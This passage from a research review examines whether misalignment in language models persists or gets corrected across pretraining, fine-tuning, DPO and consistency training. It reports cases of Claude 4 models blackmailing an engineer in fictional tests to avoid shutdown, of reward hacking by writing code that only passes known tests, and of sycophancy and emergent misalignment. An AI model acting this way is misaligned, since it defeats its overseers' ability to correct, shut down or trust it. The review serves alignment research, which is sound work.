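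Post-training also did not specifically target the fault. Its safety examples were mostly about misuse, such as toxic content and requests for dangerous information, while the test was mostly about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. The remaining 9 points show that the effects of bad late text can survive standard post-training, but they are little evidence of whether those effects would survive a targeted correction. A rate near 34 percent is also not inevitable without the added good text. On the same test and with the same system prompt, the finished 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model chose the misaligned action 13 percent of the time, and its predecessor 8 percent.

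The good text did not make the models resistant to new bad training. The team fine-tuned its four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. All four models showed emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. No kind of pretraining text gave consistent protection.

### Starting safety data partway through

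Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when safety data entered training. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, starting with text filtered to remove harmful content, and introduced the safety data of Maini and colleagues after 0, 20 or 60 percent of training. This data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In one version, they also inserted a special marker at random places in harmful text, so the model learned to predict the marker when text became harmful. A comparison model trained only on the filtered text.

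The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. The team measured it after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics. The models generated answers using either standard sampling or SafeBeam. Standard sampling picks each token at random from the ten most likely ones. SafeBeam develops ten candidate answers in parallel and discards the half that seem most likely to lead to the harmful marker.

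The best time to start depended on how the model generated its answers:

| Test | Safest start, standard sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Against optimised attacks | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

In the optimised attacks, a program searched for a string of characters that would make the model comply when added to a harmful request.

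An earlier start also means more safety data. A model that starts at 0 percent trains on the safety mixture for all 600 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion for a start at 20 percent and 240 billion for a start at 60 percent. Yet starting at 0 percent was not always best under standard sampling, as it should have been if only the amount mattered. Sam and colleagues take this as evidence that timing matters too. They suggest that a model may benefit from learning language and general facts first, because very early safety data could teach it shallow rules. With SafeBeam, starting at 0 percent usually worked best. This is less surprising, because SafeBeam depends on how well the model predicts the marker, and the earliest start gives it the most practice.

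These results don't show that the effects of early safety data last better than those of late safety data. Once the safety data began, it continued until the end of pretraining, so every model that received any was still seeing it when pretraining ended. To separate primacy from recency, one run would need safety data only in the first fifth of training and another only in the last fifth.

A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity distinguished harmful text from safe text better the earlier the safety data had started, especially with the marker. But this clearer internal distinction did not reliably lead to safer answers. Under standard sampling, the models whose safety data started at 0 percent were not the safest overall. Starting earlier did not make the models refuse more harmless requests under standard sampling, but they refused slightly more with SafeBeam.

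### The last text before post-training

Lu and colleagues tested recency more directly. DPO lowered the refusal rate of their safety copy, which finished pretraining on safety text, by about 8 percentage points less than that of their web copy. They also trained two copies in opposite orders, each on 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million of filtered web text. Averaged over three tests, DPO lowered refusal by 21 points in the copy trained on safety text last and by 36 points in the copy trained on it first, about as much as in copies with no safety text.

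In this experiment, 500 million tokens of ordinary web text, only about 1 percent of all the text the model had seen, were enough to remove the advantage, so the latent trace was easy to overwrite. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, by contrast, earlier exposure made music knowledge more durable. The two studies measured different things, since Lu and colleagues never trained their models to refuse during the early phase of pretraining.

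The effect also shrank as the final window became a smaller part of training. The team added the same 500 million tokens at later and later points and measured how much less refusal the safety copy lost than the web copy:

| Tokens before the final window | Window as a share of earlier training | Refusal protected |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.1% | 3.0 points |
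| 4 trillion | 0.01% | 0.5 points |

The middle figure varied by 4.5 points between random seeds, so it could easily be due to chance. But the team also varied the share by shrinking the window after 49 billion tokens. A window of 50 million tokens, again 0.1 percent, still had a clear effect, while one of 5 million had almost none.

If the effect of safety text depends on its share of the training data, 500 million tokens would do almost nothing at the end of the smaller Olmo 3 model's pretraining, where they would make up less than 0.01 percent. Even the model's entire midtraining, at 100 billion tokens, is only about 1.7 percent the size of its pretraining. Tice and colleagues got large changes from 500 million synthetic tokens added after 550 billion others, a share of about 0.1 percent. However, they measured behaviour that their documents described directly, which should be easier to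 change than resistance to a later stage of training.

Essays and documents about how AI should behave had no consistent effect on refusals, even though they contained more explicit refusals than the safety text. Synthetic educational text protected refusals on some tests, although it had nothing to do with safety. Even a copy trained on ordinary web text lost slightly less under DPO than a copy that went straight to SFT, which lost 38 points. DPO changed the weights of the safety and web copies by almost exactly the same amount, so the safety copy was not simply harder to change.

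The safety copy also refused more harmless requests that sounded dangerous. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The safety copy kept a general tendency to refuse after DPO, which is less useful than good judgement about when to refuse. The main result also held in Pythia, a second model family, where the web copy's refusal rate fell 25 points and the safety copy's fell 11.

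### Elasticity

Pretraining could also have a lasting influence because it uses so much data, regardless of when the model sees any of it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model tends to keep what it learned from a large dataset and give up what it learned from a small one, a tendency it calls elasticity. Further training should therefore push an aligned model back towards its pretraining behaviour.

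Their theory treats a language model as a compression program, because a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits. They consider a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and an even smaller third dataset that disturbs the model. As the third dataset grows, the model compresses the other two less well, and up to a constant factor

loss of fit to alignment data = k × loss of fit to pretraining data

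where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. Tice and colleagues used about 550 billion tokens before post-training and 4 billion in SFT, counting both passes, so k would be nearly 140. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the soft one stretches much further than the stiff one.

The theorem describes a model that has learned all three datasets together, so it doesn't account for the order of training. It implies that pretraining has the most influence because its dataset is the largest, and that it would have just as much influence if it came last. A million bad documents at the start of pretraining would have the same effect as a million at the end, contrary to what Tice and colleagues found. The proof also assumes a particular statistical pattern in how often different responses occur,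 which Ji and colleagues consider its main theoretical limitation.

Researchers fine-tuned three Llama models and saved copies of each at three points during training. They then trained each earlier copy to imitate a later copy's answers, and each later copy to imitate an earlier one's. Training later copies to imitate earlier ones gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons across models and datasets, so the researchers concluded that returning towards pretraining is easier than moving away from it. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, while the largest was 0.2268 against 0.3229.

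However, a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model is returning to an earlier state, because the unpredictability of a text limits how low the loss can go. If an earlier copy writes shorter or more repetitive answers, they will be easier for any model to imitate. To rule this out, the team would have to subtract the part of each loss that comes from the unpredictability of the answers.

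Ji and colleagues also report a rebound: models fine-tuned on more safe examples lost their safety faster when later trained on unsafe ones. Because unsafe examples teach unsafe behaviour directly, this result doesn't isolate a tendency to return to pretrained behaviour, which training on neutral data would test better.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, provide some evidence of this kind. They fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless instructions, chosen for having either the largest gradients or moderate ones. Models trained on the large-gradient examples ended up closer to their pretrained versions, further from their aligned versions, and less safe than models trained on the moderate-gradient examples. One model complied with 2 percent of harmful requests before this training, 6 percent after training on moderate-gradient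 examples, and 18 percent after training on large-gradient ones.

This fits elasticity, but at least part of it has a more ordinary explanation. Many of the large-gradient examples asked for very short answers, whereas aligned assistants usually answer at length, so training on these examples could make a model resemble its pretrained version simply by changing its style. Bach and colleagues also checked whether large-gradient examples pushed the weights back towards their pretrained values. They found modest correlations, between 0.18 and 0.41, in parts of the last layer and none in the middle layers.

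### Looking for a drift back

Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their post-trained models on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, which were unrelated to alignment. If elasticity is right, this should have moved the models back towards their pretraining behaviour. Instead, throughout this training, they generally kept the rates of misaligned choices they had after post-training. The most informative case is the model that had seen bad text throughout pretraining. Post-training had lowered its rate from 51 percent to between 21 and 27 percent, depending on the system prompt, so a drift back would have been easy to see. The stability of the model that had seen good text throughout pretraining is much weaker evidence, because post-training had barely changed its rate.

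The team had earlier reported the opposite in a draft posted on a forum for comments. After about 120 million tokens of similar fine-tuning, the baseline and the model trained on bad text seemed to return to the rates they had before post-training. The effect disappeared when the team used more data and a slightly different mixture, and the team concluded that it had been mostly noise.

The effect of the late synthetic documents is also hard to explain by quantity alone. After 550 billion tokens of other text, half a billion tokens of these documents changed the rate of misaligned choices from 45 percent to either 1 or 74 percent, depending on the documents' content. Part of that difference remained after SFT on eight times as many tokens.

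Unrelated training can still weaken some aligned behaviour. When Lu and colleagues trained their models on greatest common divisors, refusal fell by 17 points in the web copy and 6 points in the safety copy. The copies had shared all but the last 1 percent of their pretraining, so the amount of pretraining cannot explain the difference.

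## Correcting a fault after fine-tuning, and what remains of it

Lu and colleagues' arithmetic training weakened refusals by accident, but a developer who wants to remove a fault can train the model on data that directly contradict it. Researchers have mostly tested such corrections on emergent misalignment, because a few thousand bad examples reliably produce it.

### How quickly a correction works

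In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. They then gave it 44 general prompts, such as a request for ways to make money fast, and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

The researchers repaired the model by training it on correct answers, four at a time. After 35 steps on secure code, only 0.1 percent of its answers were still rated misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous case. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5 percent in the same number of steps. Thirty-five steps of four make 140 examples, but the paper reports 120 in one place and 200 in another. By any of these counts, the repair used a small fraction of the data that had caused the fault.

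The fault may be so easy to reverse because of how it spreads. "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, and found a feature that is active on toxic speech from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the faulty models behave better. Fine-tuning on bad examples therefore seems to strengthen a character that the model had already learned in pretraining. If so, the bad training added little new, and a few good examples can weaken the character again.

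On a wider set of tests, every kind of misaligned behaviour declined during the repair, but some kinds were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model that had trained on health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one that had trained on secure code. Correct data from another field was better at removing the broad misbehaviour than at removing the habit that had caused it. A developer who corrects flattery using only medical conversations could likewise see good results on general tests while the model still flatters people about their essays.

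When 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, Wang and colleagues found no misaligned answers in the behavioural test, but the toxic feature was already clearly more active than before. Measuring this feature in a repaired model could show whether anything was left that the test had missed.

### Longer answers and faster recoveries

Some very fast recoveries are partly due to the length of the corrective answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to make misaligned answers much rarer. The second round of risky advice then had little effect, so the correction seemed to have made the model resistant to it.

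The team later noticed that their safe answers, which GPT-4o had written, were much longer than the risky ones. When they repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, risky advice did misalign the corrected model again. It is less clear whether the model still recovered quickly. According to the abstract, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, but the main text still describes a recovery soon after the switch to safe advice.

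Rao and colleagues do not explain why length matters so much. One possible reason is that 40 long answers contain more tokens than 40 short ones, and so provide more training. The model may also have learned to write long, careful answers in general, which would hide the fault without removing it. Their experiment used one model and eight test questions, with 50 answers to each.

### Which data does the repairing

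Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared different kinds of corrective data while keeping the length of the answers similar. He fine-tuned the same Qwen model on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, after which 28.5 percent of its coherent answers to 56 general questions were misaligned. He then trained copies of it for another 107 steps on 1,712 examples of one kind:

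| Further training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% |
| Correct answers to questions from the bad data | 2.4% |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |

These are averages over three random seeds. The gap between ordinary chat and the corrections is 12.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.8 to 19.2. Since ordinary chat alone removed almost half the fault, a simple before-and-after test would greatly overstate what the corrections contributed. The corrections also did not have to cover the questions the model had learned to answer badly.

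None of the repaired models answered medical questions as well as the original. On a 100-point scale, the original scored 85.5, and the two models that trained on correct medical answers ended 10.5 and 12.8 points lower. This loss may be lasting, but the repair was only an eighth as long as the training that caused the fault, so more steps might have closed the gap.

Epifano also tested what happens if the developer finds bad examples before training. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers lowered the rate of misaligned answers only from 28.5 to 26.8 percent, a change that could be due to chance. Replacing the same answers with correct ones lowered it to 19.5 percent. Part of the difference arises because deletion reduces the share of bad examples in the data from 50 to 43 percent, while replacement reduces it to 37.5 percent. When Epifano deleted the same bad answers and added equally many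 correct answers to new medical questions, which also gives a share of 37.5 percent, the rate of misaligned answers was 23.1 percent. The share of bad examples therefore matters. Correcting the answers to the original questions probably helps a little more than adding correct answers to new ones, although this difference was clear in only one of two sets of runs.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested repairs across twelve kinds of data, each combining one of three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with one of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread most strongly to prompts with the same task as the bad data. Repair depended much less on matching the task. Training on correct answers from most of the twelve combinations reduced misaligned answers to nearly zero, whatever task had caused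 them.

Ordinary chat may have worked less well for Epifano because few of its questions are likely to draw harmful advice. A misaligned model can answer most of them acceptably, so training on them produces little gradient. Askin and colleagues wrote every prompt to allow both a good and a harmful answer.

The fault in Epifano's set-up was also unusually easy to repair. He trained only a rank-1 adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes one layer's output along a single direction. He then trained the same adapter to repair the fault, which could be undone by shrinking or redirecting that one change. A fault learned across all of a model's layers could be harder to remove. Epifano did not test whether his repair would survive further training.

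### Situations the correction did not cover

A repaired model may still misbehave in situations the test leaves out. Epifano cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning removed misaligned answers to the standard questions, but prompts that resembled the bad training data still triggered them. MacDiarmid and colleagues likewise found that fixes failed to carry over beyond chat-like settings.

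*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The scenarios required the models to use tools and act on their own, while nearly all of their safety training had been chat without tools.

The team considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour and concluded that it mostly had not. They think the safety training did not cover these situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. If this explanation is right, the fault arose much earlier than those in the other experiments, and nobody introduced it on purpose.

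Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well in scenarios similar to those used to test it. This reduced the average rate of misaligned behaviour across three tests only from 22 to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, and it made the original test less useful for detecting a wider problem.

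A very different dataset worked better. It consists of conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, so the AI has no decision to make and no tools to use. Three million tokens of this advice matched the result of about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better in the audits. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the team skipped the last step of data preparation, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour, the misalignment rate was 19 percent.

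Training on documents about those principles, combined with stories about AIs that behave well, also carried over to the tests, reducing the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent even though few of the stories resembled the scenario. Adding tools to chat-based safety training helped a little, even though the tools were useless for the task.

The team then checked whether the benefit would last. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had trained on documents about the principles, and put all four through the same reinforcement learning. Those three stayed ahead of the fourth throughout. Early good training had a lasting effect in this matched-run comparison, but the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour. Nobody tried to reverse the benefit, so the experiment does not show how firmly it was established.

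These results suggest that the flattering assistant would improve more from corrections that cover many kinds of situation and explain why the user is mistaken than from thousands of near-copies of the conversations in which the developer first noticed the flattery.

### Rebound and driving forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived a formula for how a step of SFT changes a model's chance of giving an aligned answer. In the simplest version, every answer is a single token. Let π⁺ be the probability of an aligned answer and π⁻ = 1 − π⁺ the probability of a misaligned one. Within the aligned answers, p⁺ is the relative probability of each, so these add up to one, and p⁻ is the same for the misaligned answers. If q is the share of each answer in the training data and η is the learning rate, then

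change in π⁺ = η π⁺π⁻ × (driving force + rebound force)

driving force = Σ p⁺q − Σ p⁻q

rebound force = −π⁺ Σ(p⁺)² + π⁻ Σ(p⁻)²

The driving force comes from the training data and is positive if the data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its misaligned ones. The rebound force depends only on the model's current answers. The sums of squares measure how concentrated those answers are, because n equally likely answers give a sum of 1/n.

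Suppose a model gives an aligned answer 90 percent of the time, always one of two equally likely refusals, and spreads the other 10 percent evenly over ten harmful answers. The sums are 0.5 and 0.1, so

rebound force = −0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.44

The formula then multiplies this by η and by π⁺π⁻, which is 0.09 here.

This force follows from ordinary gradient descent. Each step raises the scores of the training answers and lowers the score of every answer in proportion to its current probability. In the example, each refusal has a probability of 45 percent and each harmful answer 1 percent, so this downward push is 45 times as strong on each refusal as on each harmful answer. If the training data consist of the same two refusals, the driving force is 0.5, which outweighs the rebound, and π⁺ rises slightly. If the model almost never gives the training answers, the driving force is close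 to zero and π⁺ falls.

More varied training data should therefore make alignment more stable. With 20 equally likely aligned answers instead of two, the rebound force in the example shrinks from −0.44 to −0.035.

"Rebound" is a slightly misleading name, because the formula has no term for the model's past. The force works against whichever group of answers is more probable and more concentrated. If the model gave one of two harmful answers 90 percent of the time and one of ten aligned answers the rest of the time, the rebound would be +0.44 in favour of alignment, whether the harmful habit was old or new. Elasticity, by contrast, ties the pull to the amount of pretraining data.

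The full formula covers answers of many tokens and includes a kernel, a matrix of how much training on one text changes the model's predictions on another. The example uses the identity kernel, in which training on a token directly affects only that token's score. Huang and colleagues assume that training steps are small and that the kernel's structure stays roughly the same during fine-tuning. They could not measure either force in a real language model, so they tested the formula's general predictions.

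In one test, they trained two base models to refuse harmful requests using four datasets. The narrowest contained a single refusal sentence, the next had ten, and the other two had full safe answers, one in a single style and the other in ten. They then trained the models on either harmful answers or general instructions. Compared at the same level of safety, the models that had learned from narrower data became unsafe faster. This agrees with the formula, though general instructions are not entirely neutral, because they teach a model to answer every request, which directly contradicts always giving the same refusal.

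### Faster return after a correction

The formula also predicts a latent trace, because two models can have the same π⁺ but different p⁺ and p⁻.

Huang and colleagues tested this with three models of 2 to 8 billion weights. In the first stage, they taught a model one behaviour, such as giving harmful advice. In the second, they trained it on the opposite behaviour until its score returned to the original level. In the third, they repeated the first stage's training. They also ran the experiment with safe answers and with positive or negative film reviews.

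In every case, models that had trained for longer in the first stage relearned the behaviour faster in the third. A few steps of harmful training brought the fault back in the misaligned models. The learning rate stayed constant, so a declining rate can't explain the difference. Plantinga and colleagues found a similar advantage when speech models relearned a forgotten language.

The trace was also measurable before the third stage began, in how well the reversed models predicted the text from the first stage. On safe answers, one Gemma model had a perplexity of 4.0 before any of this training. After the reversal, its perplexity was 3.2 if the first stage had lasted 128 steps and 2.8 if it had lasted 1,024, even though the model gave safe answers no more often than at the start. On harmful advice, perplexity also stayed below its original level in all three random seeds, but the effect of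 a longer first stage was less regular.

Part of this drop may be unrelated to any trace. For the safe answers, the second stage used the same questions with unsafe answers, which alone could have made text on those subjects easier to predict. A model trained only on the second stage would have been a better baseline. The steady improvement with a longer first stage is stronger evidence of a trace, because all those models went through the same kind of reversal.

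The team also stopped each reversal as soon as the behaviour matched. This is the right way to show that models can behave the same and still differ, but it doesn't show how durable the difference is. A developer would probably continue a correction for some time after the model passed the test. Nobody has measured whether a correction twice as long would remove the advantage in relearning or only reduce it.

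### A stronger pull early in DPO

A lasting loss can occur without flawed data. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained the open model Mistral-7B with DPO, using either β = 0.01 for 200 steps or β = 0.02 for 200 steps followed by 0.01 for 200 more. Pollanen describes the higher β as stronger pressure from the preference data, although it is usually interpreted as a stronger anchor to the reference model.

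Pollanen scored the models by how much more probable they made a right answer than a wrong one, so a positive score means that they favoured the right answer. These are the averages over five random seeds:

| Skill | β = 0.01 only | β = 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Following a required format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

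The runs that began with the higher β ended up worse at logic and format, despite finishing at the same setting. Pollanen calls this hysteresis, a physics term for when a system's state depends on how it got there. The difference in resisting false claims, the measure closest to sycophancy, could be due to chance.

The comparison has a serious flaw, because the second group of runs trained for twice as long. Two hundred extra steps at β = 0.01 might have done the same damage, but no run tested this. The tests were also tiny, with three questions for logic, four for format and two for false claims. In a separate run at β = 0.01, the score for resisting false claims was +1.25, compared with the average of −0.75 in the table, so results on this measure vary widely. The experiment suggests that the early setting matters, but it can't separate its effect from that of longer training.

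### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also strengthen a fault by training a model on its own answers. Consistency training teaches a model to behave similarly across different samples or wordings of a question, without anyone supplying correct answers. In one common method, the model writes several answers and then trains on the one it is most confident in. If the model is consistently wrong, this could reinforce the mistake.

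Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods in 602 runs. They first gave open models of 7 to 70 billion weights one of four faults. One was reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how someone scores a task, for example by writing code that only passes the known tests. After consistency training, they measured how often the fault had become less common:

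| Fault | Runs in which it decreased |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Reliance on a spurious feature | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

Consistency training usually reduced two of the faults and had no clear effect on a third, but it made sycophancy worse in most runs. The team had produced the sycophancy by training the models on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. Although no training example rewarded a false statement, the models learned to agree and confirmed wrong answers too.

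Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that stays the same from one attempt to the next and weakens behaviour that varies. Nearly all the sycophantic answers followed one template of confirmation and praise, while the models' reward hacking, or cheating on tasks, took many different forms. A small and a large model also differed about ten times as much in their reward hacking answers as in their sycophantic ones.

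Selecting a model's most confident answers can amplify a fault. If 60 percent of its answers are flattering and it is always more confident in those, the most confident of three answers will be flattering 94 percent of the time. But in most of the experiments, the answers with the highest scores were about as misaligned as the rest, so this calculation does not explain the results in general. When the team trained models on one answer per question, with no selection, reward hacking and emergent misalignment still declined, while sycophancy hardly changed. Something about choosing or revising the answers therefore seems to worsen sycophancy.

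The effect also depended on the model's earlier training. In the base versions of Llama 3.1, consistency training raised the sycophancy rate by an average of 19.8 percentage points. In the versions already post-trained as assistants, the average change was −0.2 points. Africa and Mani therefore advise developers to correct sycophancy before using consistency training, though they did not directly compare the two orders.

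The word "entrench" in the paper's title is too strong for its evidence. The experiments show that sycophancy became more common, but they did not test whether it became harder to correct. The improvements in other faults also came with an increase in harmful help. On a separate test of harmful requests, where 0 means no harmful help and 1 is the maximum, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

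### Faults added to finished models

The main gap in this research is that researchers added most of the faults at the end of training. They took a finished assistant, or a base model with a little instruction training, taught it to misbehave and started the correction immediately. These experiments test how easily newly learned behavior can be removed. If a real model learned a mistake in the first round of alignment training, it would go through the rest of post-training before anyone tried to correct it, and later skills might have come to depend on the mistake.

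Wang and colleagues advise developers to check data near the end of training with particular care, which is sensible because a small amount of bad data can do so much damage there. But they never placed the same bad data earlier in training, so their results don't show that early mistakes matter less.

In another experiment they did vary an earlier stage, fine-tuning both the normal GPT-4o and a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Bad examples made both versions misaligned to a similar degree, so the earlier safety training gave no noticeable protection. When they instead used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers in the smaller reasoning model o3-mini, the version without safety training became considerably more misaligned. They suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning than in SFT, which agrees with the earlier calculation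 for frank replies.

Askin and colleagues trained small models from scratch in an artificial language they had designed. The pretraining data mixed two kinds of answer, one of which they designated as misaligned, in varying proportions. They then taught the models to give only aligned answers, and finally fine-tuned them on misaligned answers to a single task. When that task was hard for the models, a larger share of misaligned answers in pretraining made the misalignment spread further. Early data therefore affected how the models responded to bad training even after a complete round of alignment. The misaligned answers were scattered throughout pretraining, so the experiment shows an effect of their amount, not their position.

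None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give two copies of a model the same flawed ratings that reward flattery, one copy in the first tenth of post-training and the other in the last tenth. Both copies would then get the same correction. The experimenter would measure the remaining flattery at several points, then how quickly it returns under new flawed ratings.
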